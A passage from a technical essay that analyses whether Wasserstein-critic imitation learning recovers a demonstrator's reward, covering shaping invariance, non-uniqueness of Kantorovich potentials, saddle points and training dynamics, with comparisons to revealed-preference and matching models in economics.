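$$W_p(R_1,R_2)=\Big(\int |R_1(s,a)-R_2(s,a)|^p\,ds\,da\Big)^{1/p}.$$

This is an ordinary distance between two functions, which compares them one state-action pair at a time. It uses no coupling or ground cost.

The distance also isn't invariant to shaping. In the original rooms, the zero reward and the shaped table lead to identical behaviour, yet with $p=1$ and a sum over the four state-action pairs they are $0+0.9+1+0.1=2$ apart. Multiplying the potential by 100 raises the distance to 200 without changing what the demonstrator would do. The measured ambiguity therefore depends mostly on how large a range of shaping terms the observer includes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this problem by removing the shaping part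 of the difference before they measure it, which puts these two rewards at distance zero.

The measure might still be useful for comparing rewards after someone has removed the shaping by other means. In his first theorem, Baheri makes the much stronger claim that, under regularity conditions he doesn't spell out, the inferred reward converges to the true one as the number of demonstrations grows. His proof shows at most that the learner's expected reward approaches the demonstrator's, but he concludes from this that the reward functions converge too. The rooms are a counterexample to that step, since unlimited demonstrations there fit the zero reward and the shaped table equally well. In his theorem on noisy demonstrations, he bounds the resulting error in the reward by assuming that a bound exists. Baheri ran no experiments and left empirical validation to future work.

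The centroid has a related weakness. If all the candidates differ only by shaping, the centroid also differs from the true reward only by shaping, so it explains the original behaviour as well as any other candidate does. But there is no more reason to think it is what the demonstrator wants, and it could fail as badly as the rest in the rewired rooms. Separately, a Lipschitz critic can represent only some of the equivalent rewards, because its slope is limited.

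## What the Wasserstein dual fixes about the critic and what it leaves free

The limit on a critic's slope rules out some rewards that could explain a demonstrator's behaviour. It also determines how steep the critic is, because an optimal critic rises as fast as the limit allows wherever that helps separate the demonstrator from the learner. Before reading a critic's values as preferences, it is worth working out which of them the dual problem determines and where they come from.

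### Slope 1 where mass moves

By duality, an optimal critic $f$ satisfies $f(y)-f(x)=d(x,y)$ wherever an optimal coupling moves mass from $x$ to $y$. If $z$ lies on a shortest path from $x$ to $y$, the critic can rise by at most $d(x,z)$ between $x$ and $z$ and at most $d(z,y)$ between $z$ and $y$. These bounds sum to $d(x,y)$, so both must hold with equality, and the critic has slope exactly 1 along the path.

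*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) proves the version for straight lines, in which the critic's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere on the lines that join coupled points. Its footnotes relax the assumption that the critic is differentiable and explain the assumption that no mass stays in place. The second assumption matters more for imitation, because mass that stays at $x$ gives only the trivial equation $f(x)-f(x)=0$, and more of the learner's mass stays in place as it improves.

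This derivation doesn't measure how much the demonstrator cares. Suppose one person badly wants to stand at position 3 and another mildly likes it, and both stand there all day. Their recordings are the same, so their critics are the same. The critic's steepness comes from the ground cost. If the designer switches from metres to centimetres, the differences between the critic's values grow a hundredfold. If the ground cost counts a change in joint angle twice as heavily as before, the critic can become twice as steep in joint angle.

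Away from the transport routes, the critic is free within the slope limit. Let $K$ be the set of points where its values are already settled. At any other point $z$, an optimal critic can take any value in the range

$$\max_{k\in K}\big[f(k)-d(z,k)\big]\;\le\; f(z)\;\le\;\min_{k\in K}\big[f(k)+d(z,k)\big].$$

The dual may not fix even the relative values of the demonstrator's own states. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, point out that the critic's full rise of $d(x,y)$ holds only for coupled pairs, and they give a small two-dimensional example. The same arithmetic applies to a unit square with two learner samples at the left corners and two demonstrator samples at the right corners, where each learner sample moves one unit straight across. The critic must rise by 1 along the top and by 1 along the bottom. The only other constraint that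 matters comes from the diagonals, which have length $\sqrt2$, so the difference between the two demonstrator samples can be anything from about −0.41 to 0.41. Either sample can therefore score higher under an optimal critic.

### A critic that prefers the far end of the corridor

Demonstrator A stays at position 3. If the learner stays at 1, transport moves its mass from 1 to 3, and the function $f(x)=x$ is an optimal critic. The critic's score is $3-1=2$, which is the Wasserstein distance. But as a reward, $f$ is higher at position 6 than at position 3, where A chose to stay, so a learner that maximised it would walk past A to the end of the corridor.

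If the learner stays at 5 instead, the slope between 3 and 5 must be −1, and $f(x)=-x$ becomes an optimal critic, which is highest at position 0. The table sets $f(3)=0$, since adding a constant to a critic changes nothing, and lists what remains undetermined for several learners.

| Learner's behaviour | Values determined, given $f(3)=0$ | Range for position 0 | Range for position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
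| Stays at 1 | $f(1)=-2$, $f(2)=-1$ | −3 to −1 | −3 to 3 |
| Stays at 5 | $f(4)=-1$, $f(5)=-2$ | −3 to 3 | −3 to −1 |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | $f(1)=f(5)=-2$, $f(2)=f(4)=-1$ | −3 to −1 | −3 to −1 |
| Half at 0, half at 6 | All seven | −3 | −3 |
| Stays at 3 | None besides $f(3)$ | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |

The amount of information in the critic depends on where the learner's behavior differs from A's and by how much. The learner's behavior determines the critic completely if the learner visits both ends, but determines nothing about it if the learner already behaves like A.

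Critics that keep rising beyond the demonstrator do occur in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a critic to optimality to separate two bell-shaped distributions and found that it converged to a straight line. They saw this as an advantage because a straight line gives a generator a clear direction from anywhere. Read as a preference, though, the line would imply that moving farther beyond the data is always better.

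A much more sensible critic for A is $f(x)=-|x-3|$. It scores $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}|x-3|$ against any learner, which is the full Wasserstein distance, so it is optimal against every learner. It also ranks A's own position first. Petzka and colleagues find the same tent shape, $-|x|$, for a bell-shaped distribution at 0 with generated data centred on both sides of it. A designer could obtain this critic by always choosing the lowest value that the slope limit allows, which for A gives $-|x-3|$ whatever the learner does. That would be a reasonable precaution, but it rests on the designer's assumption that unvisited places are bad, and A never had an opportunity to show whether 6 is worse than 2.

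### Demonstrator B and two opposite critics

Demonstrator B divides its time equally between positions 0 and 4. If the learner stays at 0, half of its mass can remain there and the other half must move to 4, so $f(4)-f(0)=4$. If the learner stays at 4, half of its mass must move to 0, so $f(4)-f(0)=-4$. No function satisfies both equations. Moving the learner from 0 to 4 lowers the value of position 4 relative to position 0 by 8, although B's behavior is unchanged.

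This argument works for any demonstrator that spends time in two or more places, provided that a learner could stay at either of them. If the learner stays at one such place $p$, some mass has to move from $p$ to another such place $q$, so $f(q)$ must exceed $f(p)$ by the full distance between them. If the learner stays at $q$, $f(p)$ must exceed $f(q)$ by that distance. So a critic that is optimal against every learner exists only for a demonstrator that never leaves one spot. Xiao and colleagues didn't consider whether one critic could be optimal against several learners, but the question bears directly on their claim that the critic is a reward.

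A critic's values can therefore depend on the learner, just as a transport reward does. In B's case, if the learner spends too much time at 0, the critic assigns a higher value to 4 than to 0, which pushes the learner to spend more time at 4. This doesn't show that B prefers being at 4.

When the learner is at 2, its mass splits and moves both ways, so between 0 and 4 the critic has to be $|x-2|$, up to a constant, with a corner at the learner's position. *Primal-Dual Wasserstein GAN* (2018) proves more generally that if the critic is differentiable at a point, all the mass leaving that point moves in a single direction. Demonstrators with several destinations therefore tend to produce corners. A neural network can only round these off, so the slope it gives a learner at a corner depends partly on the rounding.

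### Uniqueness theorems and the distance cost

Under certain known conditions, the dual problem has only one solution, apart from an added constant. If those conditions held in imitation learning, the freedom described above would be peculiar to small examples.

Ford (2026), in *Quantitative Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials*, proves uniqueness when one of the two distributions has a connected support, the other has a bounded support, and the cost is smooth and satisfies a mild growth condition. A distribution's support is the smallest closed set that holds all its mass, and it is "connected" here if a path of finite length within it joins any two of its points. The positions of a robot arm that sweeps continuously through its workspace might well meet that condition. But Ford notes that the theorem covers the cost $\|x-y\|^p$ for every $p > 1$ but not for $p=1$, which is the cost in a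 Wasserstein-1 distance.

In the excluded case, where the cost is plain distance, the potential can be far from unique. Suppose the learner and the demonstrator both spread their time evenly along a continuous corridor, so that no mass needs to move. With squared distance as the cost, an optimal potential $f$ must satisfy $f(x')-f(x)\le(x'-x)^2$. For nearby points the right-hand side is much smaller than the gap between them, so $f$ has slope zero everywhere and must be constant. With plain distance, the condition is $f(x')-f(x)\le|x'-x|$, which every 1-Lipschitz function satisfies. The results differ because plain distance has a corner at $x'=x$.

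Ford also bounds how far from unique the potentials can be when a support has gaps, as any finite set of recordings does. For costs with $p$ between 1 and 2, and for small gaps, the bound scales as the gap raised to the power $1-1/p$. Making the gaps a hundred times smaller cuts the bound to a tenth when $p=2$, but only to about two thirds when $p=1.1$. At $p=1$ the exponent is zero. Ford doesn't know whether these exponents are the best possible, but the continuous corridor shows that a better exponent would not make the potentials unique at $p=1$.

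*On the Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (Staudt, Hundrieser and Munk, 2022) proves a result that comes closer to covering imitation. Its theorem for connected supports requires the cost to have a gradient only at the pairs of points between which mass moves. A distance has a gradient wherever the two points differ. Roughly, then, the theorem covers a distance cost if the learner's states fill a connected region and nearly all of their mass has to move, as happens early in training when the learner and the demonstrator are in separate rooms.

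Their other main result covers supports made of separate pieces and requires the cost only to be continuous, so the cost can be a distance. For isolated points, the potentials are unique if no proper subset of the learner's states has exactly the same total mass as a proper subset of the demonstrator's. Training batches usually violate this condition. For example, if a batch contains 64 learner samples and 64 demonstrator samples with equal weights, any ten learner samples have the same mass as any ten demonstrator samples. The two pairs of samples in the unit square violated the condition in the same way.

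Where the theorems apply, they establish uniqueness only on the two supports. For the learner at 1 and demonstrator A, they confirm that $f(3)-f(1)=2$ but don't determine $f(6)$. Staudt and colleagues note that when the cost is a metric, there are commonly several ways to extend the function to the rest of the space.

The larger problem is that even when all the conditions hold, the critic changes with the learner. Suppose the learner spends 60% of its time at 0 and 40% at 4, while B spends 50% at each. No groups have equal masses, so the critic is unique on these two positions, with $f(4)-f(0)=4$. If the learner instead spends 40% at 0 and 60% at 4, the critic is still unique, but $f(4)-f(0)=-4$. A split of 49.9% to 50.1% would also give −4. Identifying B's preferences would require the same critic whatever the learner does, but the theorems only guarantee a unique critic for each pair of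 learner and demonstrator.

### When the learner matches the demonstrator

Once the two occupancy measures are equal, every 1-Lipschitz function is an optimal critic, so after successful imitation only the slope limit constrains the critic's values. Xiao and colleagues claimed that their critic remains a valid reward after training, so the effect of their penalties at this point matters.

When the learner's distribution matches the demonstrator's, only the penalty remains in the objective. The L2 penalty is zero for every function that respects the slope limit on the demonstrator's states, so a constant, $x$ and $-x$ all do equally well. At other states, the objective doesn't constrain even the critic's slope. Any pattern the critic still shows is left over from earlier rounds of training, when it was separating the demonstrator from worse learners.

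The entropic penalty, which Xiao and colleagues offer as the alternative, behaves differently. The objective becomes

$$-\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim\rho_E\times\rho_E}\Big[e^{(r(y)-r(x)-d(x,y))/\varepsilon}\Big].$$

Each pair of states appears twice, once in each order. If the ground cost is symmetric and $\Delta=r(y)-r(x)$, the two terms together are proportional to

$$e^{-d(x,y)/\varepsilon}\big(e^{\Delta/\varepsilon}+e^{-\Delta/\varepsilon}\big).$$

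The sum in brackets is convex and symmetric in $\Delta$, and its only minimum is at $\Delta=0$. A constant critic attains this minimum for every pair, and no other critic does so on the demonstrator's states. So in the ideal limit, this version of the method ends with the same flat reward that Xiao and colleagues criticised in GAIL.

In practice the pull towards a constant may be very weak. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and two states four units apart, as in B's case, the objective differs by less than $10^{-45}$ between a critic with $\Delta=0$ and one with $\Delta=3$, which is too small to detect during training. The pull is substantial only between states whose distance is comparable to $\varepsilon$. The entropic penalty also doesn't make the critic less sensitive to the learner. The critic's optimal difference between positions 4 and 0 is about 3.97 if the learner spends 51% of its time at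 0, and about −3.97 if it spends 49%.

Gulrajani and colleagues' own penalty, which is common in Wasserstein imitation, produces a third outcome. It adds $10\,(\|\nabla f\|-1)^2$ to the critic's loss, averaged over points on lines between randomly paired samples, so it discourages slopes below 1 as well as slopes above 1. When the distributions match, a constant critic has a penalty of 10 and any function with slope 1 has a penalty of zero. Suppose the learner has joined A at position 3. The lines then shrink to that single point, and the penalty is zero only if the slope there is +1 or −1. A smooth version of the sensible critic $-|x-3|$ is flat at 3, so its penalty is 10. The critics with the lowest penalty reward the learner for leaving the demonstrator's position, and the direction is arbitrary.

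Gulrajani and colleagues thought that penalising slopes below 1 did little harm, because an optimal critic has slope 1 almost everywhere on the data. Petzka and colleagues objected that this holds only for points coupled by the optimal transport plan, whereas training pairs samples at random, and they proposed penalising only slopes above 1. Their version removes the artificial slope at the end of training and again leaves the critic free to be any function with slopes of at most 1, including a constant.

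So if a critic is still informative after exact matching, its shape comes from something other than the final comparison. It might still be a good reward, since it could still score lying on the floor below standing, as it may have learned to do in earlier rounds. But the dual problem gives no reason to expect the remaining pattern to be the right one, and none of the three penalties selects the right pattern.

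### Best responses and saddle points

The optimistic view has a better argument, which Xiao and colleagues' theorem suggests but does not prove. So far, the critic has only had to be the best response to a particular learner. A stronger requirement is that the two form a saddle point, where the learner is also optimal for the critic, so neither can improve by changing alone.

Leave out the entropy term for now. The game is

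$$\min_\pi\;\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f].$$

The learner can copy the demonstrator, which brings the value to zero, so the two occupancy measures match at any saddle point. The learner must also be optimal under the critic's reward, and since it behaves like the demonstrator, the demonstrator is optimal too. Conversely, any 1-Lipschitz reward under which the demonstrator is optimal forms a saddle point when paired with a learner that matches the demonstrator, because neither side can improve its objective.

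The saddle-point critics are therefore exactly the 1-Lipschitz rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, which does connect them to preferences. This excludes $f(x)=x$ for demonstrator A, since 6 has a higher value than 3 under that reward. It also gives B a critic that doesn't depend on the learner, which no best response could do. B's critic must assign equal value to 0 and 4 and no higher value to anything else, as minus the distance to the nearer of the two does. This fits what one would infer about someone who goes to both places freely.

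This set is very large, and it includes the zero reward for every demonstrator. It consists of the rewards that would remain possible after watching an optimal demonstrator without using transport, restricted to those that respect the slope limit. The Wasserstein distance narrows the candidates only by adding that limit.

### What the entropy term adds

Xiao and colleagues' full objective rewards the learner for randomness. Write $\lambda$ for the weight on this bonus, and let $H(\pi)$ be the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the states and actions that the learner visits. The game becomes

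$$\min_\pi\;\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

A policy is soft-optimal for a reward if it maximises average reward plus the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon showed that the entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so each reward has only one soft-optimal occupancy measure. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise says that the entropy term makes the solution of the general matching problem unique. The zero reward therefore no longer explains every demonstrator, only one who acts completely at random.

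The learner now matches the demonstrator exactly if and only if some 1-Lipschitz reward makes the demonstrator soft-optimal. If such a reward exists, a learner that copies the demonstrator cannot improve under it by changing its policy, and every critic gives the same objective value against that learner. For the converse, the game is convex for the learner and concave for the critic, so its solution includes a saddle-point critic. If the learner's policy in that solution is the demonstrator's, it must be soft-optimal for that critic.

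A choice between two neighbouring positions, one unit apart, shows what this achieves and what its limits are. Let $\lambda=1$, and suppose that choices have no later consequences.

| Demonstrator's split | Difference in value that explains it | Saddle-point critic's difference | Learner's final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 60/40 |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 1 | 73/27 |
| 95/5 | 2.94 | 1 | 73/27 |

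For the first demonstrator, the critic's slope is now 0.41 instead of 1, which correctly measures the strength of the preference. At any other slope, the learner would move away from the 60/40 split and the critic would have to adjust. This is the most favourable case for the optimistic view. The learner matches the demonstrator exactly, although best-response reasoning alone would have left the critic undetermined.

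The slope limit keeps the critic from representing the full strength of the other two demonstrators' preferences. These preferences differ a lot in strength but produce identical critics and identical learners. If the designer halves the unit of length, the two positions are two units apart, and the method then recovers 1.39 for the second demonstrator and cuts the third off at 2. The ground cost therefore caps the strength of preference the critic can represent. Demonstrator A, who never leaves position 3, always hits that cap, because no finite reward makes a perfectly consistent person soft-optimal.

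The measurement in the first row is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the demonstrator trades reward against randomness at a known rate. In tasks with several steps, that assumption identifies the reward only up to shaping. If the demonstrator's behaviour is random for some other reason, the critic's difference of 0.41 is still the unique solution of the game, but it no longer measures a preference.

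### Why the last critic may not be a saddle point

Even where saddle-point critics are meaningful, training still has to find one. Most methods alternate small updates to the critic and the learner, then keep the final versions of both.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) studies about the simplest possible case, in which the data sit at a single point, the generator produces a single movable point, and the critic is a straight line through the origin. Continuous gradient training never reaches the equilibrium. The analysis carries over to a continuous corridor. Put A at 3, the learner at $3+u$, and let the critic be $f(x)=w(x-3)$. The critic's score is $-wu$. It follows its gradient upward while the learner climbs the critic, so

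$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-u,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=w.$$

$u^2+w^2$ is constant, so the pair moves in a circle around the equilibrium. If the learner starts at position 2 with a flat critic, the critic becomes steeper as the learner moves right, and its slope reaches its maximum of 1 just as the learner arrives at 3. The learner then overshoots to 4 while the critic flattens, and returns to 3 with the slope at −1.

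So the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator twice in every cycle. Someone who stops training at one of those moments will have a perfect imitator and a critic that scores one end of the corridor or the other highest. That critic is a bad reward, because if it were frozen, it would send a new learner away from A at full speed.

Real training takes finite steps, but these do little to help convergence. The 2018 paper found that alternating updates settled into stable cycles without converging. *Accelerated WGAN update strategy with loss change rate balancing* (2020) summarises its theorems as showing that neither the original Wasserstein method nor the gradient-penalty version is guaranteed to converge, even from near the equilibrium. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer training objective produces the same circular motion without regularisation.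 In all of these examples the only equilibrium has a critic slope of zero, so a method that did converge would return a flat reward. Training may converge more readily with richer critics and real tasks, but these examples show that the last critic can't be presumed to be a saddle-point critic.

Averaging over all rounds works better in theory. Suppose the critics' average score comes within $a$ of what the best single critic would have achieved over the same rounds, and that the learners' average result comes within $b$ of the best single policy's. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the critics and $S$ the average score. The zero critic would have scored 0, so $S\ge -a$. The learners' guarantee gives

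$$S\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\bar f]-\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\bar f]+b.$$

Putting the two together,

$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\bar f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\bar f]\;\le\;a+b.$$

Under the average critic, the demonstrator is within $a+b$ of optimal. Methods that keep their average regret small drive this gap to zero even if the individual critics never stop oscillating. In the circular example, the average slope over a full cycle is 0 and the learner's average position is 3, which is the equilibrium.

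This is a standard argument about games, and it explains why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm, which returns an average reward, can have a guarantee. A Wasserstein method could also return an average, but it would have to store the critics and average their outputs, because averaging the weights of neural networks gives a different function. There is also no general proof that the regret of neural critics and policies stays small.

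Averaging the critics over rounds doesn't choose well among saddle points either. Suppose the learner imitating B spends a fraction $c$ of the rounds at position 2 and divides the rest equally between 0 and 4, while each round's critic is a best response with the lowest allowed values at 5 and 6. The critics against 0 and 4 cancel, so in the average, positions 0 and 4 have equal value and position 2 is worth $2c$ less. The difference is about 0.67 if the learner spent a third of the rounds at 2, and 0.2 if it spent a tenth of them there. Both averages make B's behaviour optimal, but the size of the difference depends on how often the learner mistakenly went to position 2.

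### How closely trained critics approach the ideal

These results concern critics that solve the dual problem exactly. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested how close a neural critic comes to the true distance under easy conditions. They used an exact solver to compute the Wasserstein distance between two collections of 10,000 small photographs each, which was 41.21. They then trained gradient-penalty critics for 300,000 updates with both collections unchanged, whereas in ordinary training the generator is updated after at most ten critic updates. Even after correction for their steepest measured slope, the critics' estimates were about a tenth of the true distance. In a separate test, a generator learned a two-dimensional pattern of eight clusters, and by the end of training the true distance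 was 6.92 times the critic's estimate.

Stanczuk and colleagues describe the ideal critic as unique up to a constant, which isn't generally true for a distance cost. Their comparison is still valid because all optimal critics have the same score.

The critic's score is its average rise along the routes of the optimal coupling, so a score of a tenth of the true distance means that the critic rises along those routes at an average of about a tenth of its steepest measured slope. An exact critic would rise at the full slope everywhere on them. The correction may exaggerate the shortfall, because a single steep spot lowers the corrected score of the entire critic. The shortfall may also be smaller for most robot states, which have far fewer dimensions than photographs, although the two-dimensional test suggests that dimension isn't the only cause.

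Sampling also adds error. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of batches from the same 20-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, where the true distance is zero, and found a large distance between them even with 10,000 samples in each. They extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. A critic trained on batches will therefore score the learner's samples differently from the demonstrator's even when the learner is perfect. The dual problem no longer constrains the critic at that stage, so sampling error can determine which way it slopes. Xiao and colleagues' main results came from a single demonstration.

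Stanczuk and colleagues found that a critic can be useful for training without solving the transport problem. A competing method that accurately estimated the distance between batches produced blurry faces, while the inaccurate gradient-penalty critic produced realistic ones. They attribute the difference to sampling error and to the poor fit between pixel-by-pixel distance and how images look. For imitation, this means that a critic's usefulness as a training signal doesn't come from its being the Kantorovich potential. That weakens the argument that the critic is a valid reward because it solves the transport dual, since the critics people actually train don't solve it. The finding doesn't show that these critics learn something closer to a preference instead, which would take separate evidence that their values track the demonstrator's reward.

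## When a transport potential or cost is the chooser's own utility

Economists have long read the dual variables, or potentials, of transport problems as prices and utilities, and in many of their models this reading is correct. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (Fahli and Galichon, 2026) distinguishes two uses of the theory. In the first, transport models how people actually allocate things, and the potentials are the prices or payoffs that support the allocation. In the second, an analyst uses transport to compare distributions, and the potentials may have no such meaning. The optimistic view of the Wasserstein critic interprets the second use as if it were the first. To judge that view, we need to know what makes the economists' reading correct in the models where it holds.

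### Shoppers and money pumps

Revealed preference is the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they buy at known prices. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) begins with a shopper and two goods, say apples and pears. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, she buys one apple and two pears for 5. When the prices are swapped, she buys two apples and one pear, again for 5. Each time she buys more of the expensive fruit. Economists call such a shopper a money pump, because a trader could buy each bundle for 4 in one period, sell it to her for 5 in the other, and make a total profit of 2.

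Let $x_t$ be the bundle bought at prices $p_t$, so that $p_t\cdot x_t$ is the amount spent. The purchases satisfy cyclical monotonicity if no reshuffling $\sigma$ of the bundles among the periods lowers the total bill:

$$\sum_t p_t\cdot x_t\;\le\;\sum_t p_t\cdot x_{\sigma(t)}.$$

This is a transport problem between a distribution over prices and a distribution over bundles, where the ground cost of pairing $p$ with $x$ is the bill $p\cdot x$. The shopper's purchases are a coupling of the two distributions, and she is free of money pumps exactly when that coupling is the cheapest one.

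The dual problem then produces her utility function. Take any function $U$ on bundles, and let $V(p)$ be the highest value of $U(x)-p\cdot x$ that anyone could reach at prices $p$. By definition, $U(x)-V(p)\le p\cdot x$ for every pair. By Kantorovich duality, some choice of $U$ turns this into an equality on every pair that the cheapest coupling uses. If that coupling is the shopper's own, then

$$U(x_t)-p_t\cdot x_t=V(p_t)$$

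in every period, which means that she always bought the bundle with the most utility net of its price. Earlier economists had proved that cyclical monotonicity holds exactly when such a utility function exists, and Lanier and colleagues extend the result to infinite data using transport theory.

If the shop changes its prices, the shopper buys different things, but $U$ still solves the new dual problem as long as she maximises the same $U$. By contrast, moving the learner from position 0 to position 4 reversed the slope of a critic trained against demonstrator B.

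The data may not determine $U$ exactly. If someone buys a book at a price of 5 and refuses it at 9, the book is worth between 5 and 9 to her. If the price varies continuously and she stops buying at 7, it is worth 7. Lanier and colleagues prove more generally that, with finitely many bundles, utility on the bundles bought is unique up to an added constant if the range of prices has no gaps. Their other theorem requires the purchases to fill a connected region. Both theorems concern concave utility functions, with utility measured in money, so the scale isn't the analyst's arbitrary choice, as it is with a critic.

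### The cost is a theory of the shopper

Using $p\cdot x$ as the ground cost assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to the shopper in every period. Suppose a shopper buys one loaf when a loaf costs 1 and two when a loaf costs 2. She fails the test because she pays 5 in total, while the swapped purchases would have cost 4, but she may have had more to spend the second time.

*A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) describes a test that allows for this. The test replaces the cost with $\log(p\cdot x)$, which turns cyclical monotonicity into a different axiom that tests for a utility function that scales in proportion to the bundle. The bread buyer passes because both pairings now cost $\log 4$, so the same purchases are irrational under one ground cost and sensible under the other. Unlike the cosine distance between two robot states, a ground cost in this literature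 is therefore a claim about the chooser, which someone can dispute with evidence about how people spend money.

Lanier and colleagues also apply the dual to a shopper who makes mistakes. The trader's largest possible profit then equals the least utility that the shopper could have wasted under any utility function, which is 2 for the fruit buyer. The utility functions that come closest to explaining her purchases are the ones that fully explain the trader's cheaper reshuffling of them.

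The reshuffled shopper may not correspond to any real person. Lanier and colleagues show that the real shopper's utility function is among the best-fitting ones if the prices she has in mind follow the same distribution as the true prices. A shopper who always has last month's prices in mind meets this condition when prices are stationary, and if prices alternated, that habit could produce exactly the fruit purchases above. The condition fails for a shopper who always forgets a 10% sales tax. If a book is worth 7 to her, she will buy it at up to 7.70 including tax, and the method will report its value as 7.70. Her purchases look perfectly consistent, so the error can't be detected from them.

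### Working backwards from a matching

In the shopper's case, the ground cost is known and the potential is unknown. Inverse optimal transport instead infers the cost from an observed coupling, assuming that the coupling is optimal or nearly so. *Nonlinear Inverse Optimal Transport* (2023) gives the example of inferring people's preferences from which shops they use.

Stuart and Wolfram (2019), in *Inverse optimal transport*, apply the idea to migration between six European countries, treating the recorded flows as a noisy view of an optimal plan. The records are very noisy, with Germany counting 136,927 arrivals from Poland while Poland counted 14,417 departures. Even perfect data would not determine a general cost table, because by their count six countries give 35 equations for 39 unknowns. They therefore put a prior distribution on the costs and compute which costs are plausible given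 the data. They also study a model with fewer unknowns, in which costs are assigned only to shared borders.

Adding entropy to the transport problem makes the ambiguity easy to calculate. Li, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Match via Inverse Optimal Transport*, use the standard formula for the optimal plan, which with an entropy weight of 1 is

$$\pi_{ij}=e^{\,a_i+b_j-C_{ij}}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of matching $i$ with $j$, and the numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$ adjust until the plan's rows and columns have the right totals. If we add a constant to a whole row or column of $C$, the corresponding $a_i$ or $b_j$ changes to compensate and the plan stays the same. We can therefore recover the cost from the data only up to terms that depend on $i$ alone or $j$ alone.

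Suppose a factory employs equal numbers of morning people and night people, and has equal numbers of places on its early and late shifts. The table shows the observed matching and two sets of costs that each produce it.

| Match | Observed share | First cost table | Second cost table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning person, early shift | 40% | 0 | 3 |
| Morning person, late shift | 10% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
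| Night person, early shift | 10% | 1.39 | 4.39 |
| Night person, late shift | 40% | 0 | 0 |

In the first table, each group prefers the shift that most of its members work. In the second, everybody prefers the late shift, and morning people mostly work early because night people mind it more. The tables differ by 3 for every early shift. Half of the workers must take that shift under any arrangement, so the extra cost can't affect who takes it. The matching does determine one number, the total cost of the two mismatches minus the total cost of the two good matches:

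$$C_{12}+C_{21}-C_{11}-C_{22}=\log\frac{0.4\times0.4}{0.1\times0.1}\approx 2.77.$$

Both tables give 2.77. Morning people are relatively better suited to the early shift, but whether they like it is anyone's guess.

Adding one-sided terms to the cost leaves the optimal matching unchanged, just as potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a Markov decision process. There are other identifiability problems too. Fahli and Galichon point out that without entropy regularization, an optimal matching only gives inequalities that the cost must satisfy, not its value. With regularization, the scale of the cost can be identified only if the entropy weight is known.

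Li and colleagues do find one case with a unique answer. If the rows and columns refer to the same set of things and $C$ is a distance, then the table is symmetric with a zero diagonal, which leaves only one possible $C$. With the shares above, the distance would have to be 1.39. A ground cost between robot states is usually meant to be a distance, so this result could apply to imitation. Applied to an entropy-regularised coupling between a learner and a demonstrator, it would recover the cost that produced the coupling, which is the designer's own ground cost.

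### People who stay unmatched

Observing people who could have matched but didn't is a better way to identify the one-sided terms. In *Cupid's Invisible Hand*, Galichon and Salanié (2021) study markets in which partners can compensate each other freely, with marriage as the main example. Each person has a recorded type, such as an age group, and tastes that the researcher can't see. Under their assumptions, the resulting matches maximise total surplus, while each person just picks the best available type of partner or stays single.

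The entropy in their model comes from those private tastes, which lead people of the same recorded type to choose differently. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, added entropy to a transport reward to make the problem faster to solve by computer.

Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026), in *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility*, give the formula for the most popular version, due to Choo and Siow. If $\mu_{xy}$ counts the matches between types $x$ and $y$, and $\mu_{x0}$ and $\mu_{0y}$ count the unmatched people of each type, the joint surplus is

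$$\Phi_{xy}=\log\frac{\mu_{xy}^2}{\mu_{x0}\,\mu_{0y}}.$$

With 40 couples and 20 single people on each side, the surplus is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Raising the number of single people to 80 on each side lowers the surplus to about −1.39, which means a typical pair would be better off apart and the couples who formed had unusual tastes. Without data on single people, the formula becomes $2\log\mu_{xy}+a_x+b_y$ with arbitrary $a$ and $b$, the same ambiguity as in the factory example.

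Even the complete formula requires an assumption about the distribution of private tastes. Galichon and Salanié prove that matches identify the surplus for any *given* distribution. Chiappori and colleagues add that data from a single market can't identify the distribution as well unless the researcher restricts the surplus. The alternative is to pool several markets. Learning a reward from one demonstrator had the same limit, and demonstrations under several transition laws helped for much the same reason. The surplus is also joint to the couple. Researchers can use the model to calculate what each partner receives in equilibrium, but that includes any compensation from the other, so it isn't a pure measure of how much one type likes another.

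### Whose problem the potentials describe

The shopper's preference is the potential in the transport problem, because the market supplied the cost. For the matched couples, the preference is instead the cost, or minus the cost, and the potentials are payoffs that change whenever the number of people on either side changes.

| | Revealed preference | Matching markets | Wasserstein imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
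| Distributions matched | Prices and bundles | Two groups of people | Learner's and demonstrator's behaviour |
| Source of the coupling | The shopper's purchases | The participants' choices | A solver, or none computed |
| Source of the cost | Market prices | Unknown preferences | The designer, or a trained network |
| What represents preferences | The potential on bundles | The cost, up to one-sided terms | Nothing, without a further assumption |

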